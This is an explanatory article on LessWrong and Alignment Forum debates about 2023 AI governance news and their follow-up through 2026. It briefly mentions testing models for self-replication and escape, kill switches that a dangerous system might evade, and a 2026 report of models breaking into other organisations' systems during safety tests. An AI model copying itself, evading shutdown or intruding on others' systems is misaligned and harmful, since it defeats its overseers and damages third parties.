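# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discussed AI governance news in summer 2023

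## The events of summer 2023 and how the forums reported them

LessWrong is a public discussion website that hosts much of the debate about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that it could, founded the site in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well, and AI has since become its largest subject. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, linked site for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend.

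Between June and September 2023, governments and AI companies announced a series of measures on the safety of advanced AI, and people on LessWrong argued about them as the news came in. They disagreed over who could make the technology safer: the companies building it, legislators, or technical experts in government.

### The two sites

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and post, but only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, where everybody else can comment. Most LessWrong posts never appear on the Alignment Forum.

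Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total is called karma. Karma roughly measures both attention and approval. A vote from a long-standing user counts for more than a vote from a newcomer. A post that appears on both sites has a second score, which LessWrong marks with the Greek letter omega.

The same people also used a third site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them by then ranked AI among the most serious dangers. Users often posted the same item on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum within hours.

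### Why they were following policy at all

For most of LessWrong's history, its writers treated the danger from AI mainly as a technical problem, and few expected politicians to take it seriously. Two events in May 2023 changed their expectations.

On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Digital Watch collected the hearing's testimony in *Oversight of AI* (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a LessWrong post, noted that Altman did not correct this misreading and went on to talk about employment. Later in the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency to license AI work above a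 certain scale of capability, and tests that a model would have to pass before release. One LessWrong commenter thought this was the most important outcome of the hearing, because somebody had loudly proposed checking the most advanced models for dangerous properties and, as far as the commenter could tell, nobody had objected.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

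A short exchange on LessWrong in June suggests that expectations were changing quickly. Under a post about Britain's new AI team, the user Dumbledore's Army hoped that suitable readers would apply and "try to get a major government interested in x-risk" (existential risk, which includes extinction). Vaniver replied that the British government was already interested, and that the open question was whether its actions would help or hurt.

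### What happened, in order

- **18 June.** The UK government, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, named Hogarth as chair of a new AI safety team with an initial £100 million. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently published a *Financial Times* article calling for a slower race towards "God-like" AI.
- **21 July.** The White House announced eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed up on 12 September, as the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
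- **25 July.** Blumenthal's subcommittee heard three witnesses, whom the Senate Judiciary Committee listed under *Oversight of A.I.* (2023): Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. All three wanted binding rules.
- **26 July.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice, with a joint announcement that Anthropic published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023).
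- **7 September.** Hogarth's team published its first progress report and changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

The three American events fell within six days, and the same few organisations took part repeatedly. Anthropic, for example, signed the White House commitments on a Friday, sent its chief executive to the Senate the following Tuesday and co-founded the industry body the next day.

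### Four terms

The word "frontier" caused some confusion that summer. People generally used *frontier model* for a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable level of its time. The White House text used a narrower definition, which Ee and O'Brien quoted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*: models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of the current frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so on the day the companies signed, the promises about particular models did not apply to any model the public could use.

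The Frontier Model Forum adopted similar wording, covering models that exceed "the most advanced existing models" and can do a wide variety of tasks. Read strictly, this test is slightly odd because a finished model is itself an existing model, but nobody seems to have read it that way.

*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns during training. They matter for policy because anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and no one can take it back. *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, from the Center for AI Safety, described an example from July 2023. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model with an account of the model's safety features, and within a week someone released an "uncensored" version.

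*Red-teaming* means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful things. The seven companies promised to check in particular whether a model could help with biological weapons, be used for offensive hacking or copy itself. An *evaluation* is a more structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and another team should be able to repeat it. In May, Altman had given the senators the example of testing whether a model can replicate itself and escape from its developer's computers.

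The two activities overlap, and people used the words loosely, but the choice of word could matter. One LessWrong commenter objected that the White House wrote "testing" while OpenAI's own version used "red-teaming", which the commenter considered much less than testing.

### How the news arrived

Most of the news first appeared in linkposts, in which a user shares a document from elsewhere, often with extracts, for discussion. Some linkposts contained very little. *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (ojorgensen, 2023) gave two sentences on who Hogarth was, a passage from his Twitter thread, a link to a form for people who wanted to help, and a disclaimer of any connection with the Taskforce. It was as much a job notice as a news item, and both of the comments under it treated it that way. In September another user posted long extracts from the Taskforce's report, including its lists of advisers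 and partner organisations, under the title *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

The quality of a linkpost depended on which document its author used. The LessWrong post on the White House commitments reproduced the administration's short bulleted summary. Commenters added the fuller text from OpenAI's website, which contained details the argument depended on, including the restriction to future models and the mention of self-replication. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise told readers to read the full document, not just the fact sheet.

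Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card-game player, writes a very long weekly digest of AI news and copies it to LessWrong. Issue 22, from the last week of July, covered all three American events, along with new settings for ChatGPT, Elon Musk's plans for the company xAI and a supposed room-temperature superconductor. Mowshowitz gave a verdict on each of the White House promises and was positive about the White House overall. The issue also included a list, compiled at his request, of the AI bills then before Congress, most of which he considered beside the point.

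The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was shorter and written for people with no technical background. Issue 16 led with the commitments and gave the Senate hearing one line in its list of links, noting that all three witnesses had signed the extinction statement. It went out too early to cover the Frontier Model Forum. The newsletter was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Center was hardly a detached observer, since it had organised the extinction statement and by September was one of the Taskforce's partners.

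Volunteers watched the Senate hearings and typed up the parts they thought others on the forums would want. The May session ran about three hours and the July session about two and a half. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers the July session. It was expected to be a handful of quotations, like those the same person had collected from the May hearing, but so much of the July session dealt with extinction and related dangers that the post became something close to a transcript. The first commenter had failed to find the post and nearly typed up the whole session again, and so asked for the hearing's official title to be added to the post's name.

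For a few days, these transcripts may have been the easiest way to read what the witnesses had said, until Hendrix (2023) published a full version, *Transcript*, on the website Tech Policy Press on 29 July. But the volunteers chose passages for their relevance to extinction, which gave a skewed impression of what was discussed. Diziet (2023), in *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, posted to LessWrong on the day of the May hearing, reported that the senators had mostly discussed more immediate issues such as job losses, bias and election interference. That emphasis is not apparent from the quotations in the other LessWrong post.

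Something similar happened in July. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, submitted a newspaper article about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on workers, and the printed record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), includes it. The volunteer's version reduces Hawley's complaint about the industry's labour practices to an aside in square brackets.

Some organisations also posted their proposals directly on LessWrong. Conjecture, a London AI company campaigning for strict controls, published its advice to Hogarth there as *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*. Later in the year, a researcher preparing recommendations for another group, Convergence Analysis, posted *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, which summarised the Taskforce's first report and the plans for Britain's AI summit. The researcher thought the notes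 were worth sharing even if the group never used them.

### How much attention the news drew

These posts did not draw much attention by LessWrong's standards. The site's most popular posts of 2023 earned several hundred points, while the linkpost on Hogarth's appointment has 64 points and the two comments already described. The White House linkpost drew ten comments, some long and angry. *Frontier Model Forum* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) relayed the companies' announcement the day it came out and earned 27 points. It still had no comments in a copy of the page saved in March 2026.

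Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were at least as interested. A notice about Hogarth by ojorgensen reached 111 points there, and Stein-Perlman's post on the Frontier Model Forum reached 40. Three people exchanged seven comments under Stein-Perlman's post, mostly about why Meta was missing and whether that was a good sign. Only the White House news seems to have been discussed more on LessWrong, since a post about it on the Effective Altruism Forum drew four comments.

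These numbers do not show which events people thought most important. Nearly everyone on the site welcomed Hogarth's appointment and found little in it to dispute, whereas the White House published a list of promises that a critic could criticize line by line. Some of the attention also went to Mowshowitz's digest, where votes for one item can't be separated from votes for the rest. The commenters on issue 22 argued about other subjects, namely whether GPT-4 had got worse and whether film studios should be able to buy an actor's likeness.

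Governance news appeared mostly on LessWrong. Neither the Hogarth linkpost nor the one on the Frontier Model Forum shows the omega score that would mark it as an Alignment Forum post, and such news fell outside that site's purpose. But Paul Christiano, one of the Alignment Forum's best-known contributors, joined the Taskforce's advisory board in September, alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

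## Whether the companies' own promises would make AI safer

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes eight promises that seven companies made on 21 July. Some are much more demanding than others. The table lists them alongside the verdicts from Mowshowitz's digest.

| | What the companies promised | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test models, using staff and outside experts, for risks including biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias | A great first step, but much weaker than necessary |
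| 2 | Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous abilities and ways round safeguards | Unambiguously good |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff | Important, and groundwork for refusing to let companies release weights |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Welcome, because companies easily neglect it |
| 5 | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | Worthwhile, but no direct protection against extinction |
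| 6 | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models | Good, though companies mostly did this already |
| 7 | Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other harms to society | A slightly worrying emphasis |
| 8 | Develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer | Not a meaningful commitment |

Only the promises that mentioned particular models were limited to models beyond the existing frontier. The promise to research bias and privacy, for example, took effect at once. The text set no deadlines or penalties and gave nobody the job of checking compliance.

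The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

### Why some readers were pleased

Mowshowitz's approval rested partly on an argument about competition. Each company might prefer that everyone test carefully before releasing a model, but a company that does so alone loses time to its rivals. This is a collective action problem, and if all the main competitors make the same promise, testing carefully puts each at less of a disadvantage. Mowshowitz thought that voluntary agreement "with the proper teeth", where available, was almost always the best solution to such problems. He admitted that the promise on testing did not have those teeth yet.

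Mowshowitz also doubted that the White House had forced the companies into the agreement, although a Bloomberg headline described them as about to agree to a demand. He presumed that most of them wanted the agreement, with Meta a possible exception, and that they could use it as cover if investors asked questions.

He expected the agreement to prepare the way for legislation and to bring in more companies. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. His argument about legislation is plausible, since a company that has publicly agreed to outside testing will find it harder to tell Congress that such testing is unworkable.

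On LessWrong, the alignment researcher Alex Turner noticed that the companies had promised to test whether models could copy themselves. People who feared extinction had worried about this for years, because a model that can spread to other computers may be very hard to switch off. A White House document now listed the risk alongside bias and discrimination.

In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety also strongly supported the promises and singled out those on testing and information sharing. It hoped they would lead to "binding and detailed commitments".

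### What the critics said

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, welcomed most of the text but objected to the eighth item. He read it as a promise to build frontier models, and he wanted the companies to promise to slow down. Zach Stein-Perlman questioned that reading. The item's heading gives it some support, since it includes the words "develop and deploy frontier AI systems". The paragraph beneath is milder and has the companies "support research and development" of systems that could help with society's greatest challenges. Mowshowitz thought the item changed nothing, because the companies would do these things anyway if they could do them safely.

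The user jbash went further and saw nothing in the list that would reduce the risk of extinction. This seems too strong, since testing for self-replication might reveal a dangerous model early, and good security might keep one from being stolen. But both depend on what a company does next, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the text did not specify how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that its model helped people make biological weapons, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test. Jeffrey Ladish, whose reaction Mowshowitz passed on, was broadly pleased but wanted the companies to commit in advance to a sensible response if testers found a capability that threatened human existence.

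Another commenter went through the promises one by one and argued that their costs would entrench rich firms. Google can indeed afford outside testers, insider-threat programmes and bounty schemes more easily than a start-up can. In July 2023, though, a small firm could avoid these costs by not signing. The objection becomes more serious if the promises become law or customers start to insist on them.

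Noosphere89 objected to the scope of the commitments. Under the July wording, a company that trained a model about as powerful as GPT-4 had no specific obligations for it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced, which made much more sense for companies behind the frontier.

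Noosphere89 also called the watermarking promise impossible, which DanArmak questioned. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content, and it may well be impossible to make one that nobody can remove. But the companies had promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", and provenance can just mean a record attached to a file that identifies the service or model that created it. The promise also excluded written text, as Ee and O'Brien noticed, and content that people could easily distinguish from reality. A company could do much of this in 2023, although people could disagree about what counts as "robust".

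### The Frontier Model Forum

The second promise included setting up or joining a forum to develop shared safety standards. Four signatories did so five days later. According to the announcement that Stein-Perlman relayed, the Forum aimed to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and others, and support applications that help with society's greatest challenges. Its early research would focus on a public library of tests for frontier models. Members had to develop and deploy such models and show a "strong commitment" to their safety.

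Mowshowitz thought the announcement was exactly what one would want to hear, but also "not distinguishable from cheap talk". Cheap talk is a game theory term for statements that an insincere speaker can make as easily as a sincere one, so a listener can't use them to tell the two apart. In describing how the Forum would work, the announcement mentioned an advisory board, a charter, a working group and an executive board, and Mowshowitz complained that this described organisations of this kind in general.

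He was also concerned that it did not mention extinction. It came closest in a remark by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that AI must remain "under human control". The omission was presumably deliberate, since leaders at three of the four founding companies had signed the extinction statement in May.

The Frontier Model Forum has lasted and grown. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, which settled the question readers of the Effective Altruism Forum had been asking about Meta. The Frontier Model Forum has also published technical reports on how companies can put their safety frameworks into practice. Mowshowitz could not be sure of this much in 2023, but it does not show whether membership has ever led a company to delay or change a model.

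### Would promises lead to law or replace it?

The economist Robin Hanson speculated that the commitments would discourage further action. Mowshowitz summarised the reasoning as "something had to be done, this is something and we have now done it". He thought Hanson was wrong about how governments behave, and that Hanson believed this partly because he saw no need for action. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would be a "building block" for regulation or a "blocker" to it.

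Vague promises without penalties could still be very useful if Mowshowitz was right, because somebody would later make them precise and enforce them. But if Hanson was right, even promises that the companies kept might do harm by taking the place of stronger rules.

In February 2025, the forecaster Wildeford described in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* how such commitments might become binding. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and American regulators later based formal rules on them. Courts can also use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent, so a promise that most of an industry keeps may acquire some legal force without a new statute.

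The same essay gave reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and an industry can learn from its accidents only if it survives them. Companies can also withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far. It breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Three of them cover the promise on model weights: whether the company describes cybersecurity for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

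Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. It is hard to say, for example, when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

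The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the others, came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider-risk programme. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list, including self-replication, which Turner had been pleased to see there.

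The companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance, at 92%. That figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full scores. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which counts against the claim that the promise was impossible to keep, although the researchers did not test whether anyone could remove the watermarks.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed the companies to publishing what they were doing. A firm with excellent security might sensibly keep the details private and score zero. A firm could also earn a point while doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption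 on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also don't show that the promises caused anything. Mowshowitz noted in 2023 that companies were mostly publishing reports on their models already, and companies could earn some of the points for habits like this. Measuring the effect of the promises would require knowing what the companies would have done without them.

The same problem affects the most striking pattern. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped them, but they were also large or specialised developers with safety teams and a lot of public attention, and the Forum admits only companies that already show a commitment to safety. A little of the gap comes from the scoring, since on one indicator companies got a point for belonging to a body that shares information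 about risks, and most of the companies that got it did so through the Forum.

The indicators' omissions matter at least as much to the LessWrong argument as the scores, because a company could score 100% and still not impress jbash. No indicator covers whether a company has ever held back a model because of a test, since the White House text did not include this. Under one indicator, companies even get a point for supporting the development of frontier AI systems that address society's greatest challenges, the item Habryka had objected to.

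Safety testing has also turned out to carry its own risks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that by early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during safety testing. All three had signed the July 2023 commitments. They were doing the kind of testing they had promised, and they told the public when it went wrong, but the commitments did not address the possibility that the tests themselves might do damage.

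### More promises in 2026

Hanson's prediction looked wrong at first. In October 2023, three months after the commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that placed binding requirements on AI developers. Stuart Russell had already urged senators to go beyond the voluntary promises, and several states later made some of those promises binding. But the next administration rescinded the order, while the voluntary promises stayed in place. Congress has still not turned them into law.

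Instead the White House has arranged another voluntary agreement. On 4 August 2026 it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle a framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Nolan, developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and the model will reportedly stay in a high-security environment with limited access even for the company's staff. This goes further than the 2023 promises, which did not include giving officials a model to examine.

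The public, however, could read the 2023 promises. The administration did not plan to publish the new framework and had still not done so on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Researchers can't repeat Wang and colleagues' exercise on the new framework because they don't know exactly what the companies agreed to. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that even "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", two of the terms that determine which models the framework covers, had no clear definition.

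The framework has also revived the argument about rich firms. The framework appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, and some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The LessWrong commenter who made this objection in 2023 had little evidence for it. The objection looks stronger now, although smaller companies' fears of harm are so far only expectations, and nobody has measured the harm.

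Three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that it was modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, but that the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

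In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, 李 (2026) writes that one of the new body's jobs would be to specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. This suggests that the Forum had not settled the question in three years. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and had drafted an order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

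Hanson predicted roughly this outcome, but his reason only partly explains it. The federal plan stalled because powerful companies opposed it, and there is no sign that officials thought the 2023 promises had dealt with the problem. Telling the industry to go first is closer to Hanson's reasoning. A comment in the same report, from someone who had been involved in the Forum's work, is also closer to it: companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

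The newest promises are a few days old. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December that leading developers had agreed to ten principles for responsible AI, two months after King Charles III invited them to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all signed the White House commitments in 2023.

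## Whether Congress should license, test and recall AI systems

Blumenthal opened the 25 July hearing by thanking the White House for the companies' commitments, then called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted to write "real laws, enforceable laws" and asked the three witnesses what to put in them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, the witnesses agreed on most of what the laws should include and differed more over which danger to stress.

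### What the witnesses wanted

Dario Amodei focused on biological weapons, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, which gives the public some protection. The AI tools of 2023 could fill in a few of those steps, though unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, if progress continued at the same rate, AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

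Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, with outsiders and government security experts running some of them. He also wanted money for the science of testing, because it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing the model widely. He thought these measures supported one another, because a secure lead over other countries would give America time to impose strict rules on its own companies, and those rules would be "a rubber stamp" without good measurement.

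Yoshua Bengio offered the senators four factors that governments could act on:

- **Access:** who can use a powerful system, and under what duties.
- **Alignment:** whether the system acts as its makers intend.
- **Raw intellectual power:** how capable it is, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data.
- **Scope of action:** how much harm it can do, either directly through the internet or by influencing people.

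The division is useful because a government can work on one factor while another remains unsolved. In 2023, for example, a government could restrict access even though nobody could guarantee alignment.

Bengio wanted licences for developers, independent audits, and at least as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also wanted research on defences against rogue AI, since some people will ignore any rule. He argued that non-profit laboratories in several countries should do this work, in case one of those countries stopped being a democracy. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100", but did not explain the calculation to the senators.

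Stuart Russell supported licensing and outside testing, and added four proposals. He said people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. He also said every system should have a kill switch that must be activated if the system breaks into other computers or copies itself. The government should force companies to recall systems that break the rules, he said, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

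The argument for recalls was partly about money. Russell had seen estimates that $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build AI that matches people at everything, and he thought no government agency could keep up with that. But a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to spend its own money understanding how the product worked.

Blumenthal had already concluded that America needed a new agency, and he wanted it to fund research on defences as well as enforce rules. Russell and Bengio agreed that an agency was needed. Bengio argued that Congress could not write all the rules into a statute because nobody could yet say what they should be in three years' time. Amodei didn't mind who ran the tests as long as they started soon. Blumenthal also worried that the industry would capture its regulator, and wanted citizens to be able to sue AI companies directly.

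He dismissed the prospect of a pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." He said companies were in a gold rush with few law enforcers. He did not discuss whether a pause would be a good idea. Bengio and Russell had both signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause, but neither responded to his remark.

### How Mowshowitz judged the hearing

Like the volunteer transcriber, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #22*, noticed a change since May. He called the hearing a clear improvement, with more concrete policy and far more about extinction. He thought Blumenthal was really trying to understand the subject. He was less impressed by Hawley, who spent his first round of questions on whether Google might build Anthropic's model into its search engine and seemed unaware that Google had its own AI laboratory. But he thought Hawley asked one very good question,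 which was what one or two things Congress should do right now.

Mowshowitz worried mainly about what Amodei chose to emphasize. Amodei's written testimony called the long-term risks, including the risk to human survival, "at least potentially real" and concentrated on dangers two to three years away. Mowshowitz considered this a failure to confront what was needed. Legislators who hear mostly about biological weapons may well write a law about them, which would do little about an AI system that nobody can control.

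Amodei's reply to Hawley was also a reasonable answer to Mowshowitz. He said that a government that started by testing for one danger could build on that to test for many others later. He also told the senators that truly autonomous models might arrive not long after the biological risks. Mowshowitz accepted that the strategy was not obviously wrong and might prepare the way for stronger measures.

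He also thought kill switches would fail when people needed them most, presumably because a system dangerous enough to need one might be able to get around it.

### Did Russell propose a ban on language models?

Mowshowitz asked whether Russell's standards amounted to "a full ban on LLMs" (the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude), and added that this might not be the worst outcome.

Part of the inference is sound. Russell said that a company should not get a recalled system back on the market until it could show that the system would "never do that again". Nobody can show this for a language model, because people can't fully interpret its weights and a new prompt may always bring out something the testers missed. Russell's list of offences included defamation, which any chatbot of 2023 might commit by falsely accusing a real person of a crime. He also ruled out the excuse that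 these models have no notion of truth. If regulators had applied all this literally, they would eventually have recalled every language model, and none could have returned to the market.

But Russell's comparison suggests a looser standard. His example of a mathematical guarantee was nuclear power, where designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The figure later rose to 10 million years. This is a limit on how often something goes wrong, and a regulator could set one for chatbots and tighten it over time. The rate would be harder to estimate for a chatbot than for a reactor, since some users try to make the chatbot fail.

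The rest of the inference is weaker. Mowshowitz took Russell to mean that AI companies should run only provably safe code. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Russell was talking about computers in general. He wanted them to refuse any program they could not prove safe, so that bad actors would have nowhere to run a dangerous AI. Whether a language model could run on such a computer depends on what "safe" means. An engineer might prove that the software running a model can't tamper with other programs, but be unable to prove anything about the model's advice.

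Russell wanted provably safe AI to become compulsory, but only once somebody had invented it. "Until then, we need real regulation and a pervasive culture of safety," he said, which makes little sense if he expected unproven systems to disappear at once. So he did not propose a ban, though a strict enough regulator could have turned his recall rule into one. Mowshowitz suggested a milder version of the rule, in which a company would have to show that it could control serious risks in general.

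### Should people worried about AI have known the bills?

The same issue of the digest covered a complaint by the journalist Ezra Klein. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Klein asked the host, Rob Wiblin, whose AI proposals in Congress he found most interesting. Wiblin said he wasn't following American politics closely enough to know. Klein said this kept happening with his friends, who thought AI might kill everyone but had not read the speech on AI by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and had never heard of Ted Lieu, a congressman working on the subject.

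Wiblin later replied that he followed Britain more closely because it showed more promise, and that some people were already doing this work in Washington without giving interviews. Mowshowitz argued that a few people should know the bills in detail, and that most should bother only if the details would change what they did. He also noted that experts tend to recommend more attention to their own subject.

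Mowshowitz then went through about two dozen bills. One would have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which he supported but expected to change little. Others covered deepfakes in election advertising, AI training for federal managers, and whether AI could prescribe drugs. None would have required developers to get a license or test their systems for safety before release. The two he considered most real, Lieu's expert commission and a cabinet-level task force, would have produced reports. The provision closest to Amodei's warning was part of a general pandemic bill and called for assessing AI threats to health security. He considered it good but minor.

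This is a convincing answer to the question Klein put to Wiblin. But Klein had a better argument, which was that policy depends on a surprisingly small number of relationships, and that a report with seven readers can matter if five of them are congressional staff. Mowshowitz conceded that this work was probably neglected, but pointed out that this was a different argument from telling everyone to read the bills.

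Later events favour Klein here, since the offices of Lieu, Hawley and Blumenthal would have been good ones to get to know in 2023. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Lieu was promoting a bill to make AI companies build in a human-activated kill switch, and was privately urging Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI. Hawley and Blumenthal were still working together on AI legislation.

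### Did Congress act in time?

All of this mattered only if Congress could pass a serious law aimed at the right dangers before they arrived. The senators had doubts too. Hawley said he had seen a lot of talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" on meaningful legislation. Amy Klobuchar warned that without quick action Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

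Blumenthal and Hawley followed up in September 2023 with a framework for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. Congress did not enact it.

The tone in the Senate had changed greatly by May 2025. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, appeared before the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a European-style system of prior government approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

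The subject returned in 2026 largely because people were frightened. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their products might threaten human existence. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That is close to what the witnesses had asked for in 2023.

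Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a licence to develop advanced AI or a safety test before its release.

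The elections may change this. Democrats won both chambers, and Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both candidates on 19 November that the Senate was acting "too slowly", and asked for a select committee on AI and a plan ready for the new leader's first day. Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

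Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes most bills need there. Trump can also veto any bill that passes.

### What the states did

State legislatures moved faster than Congress. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time as New York's and is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

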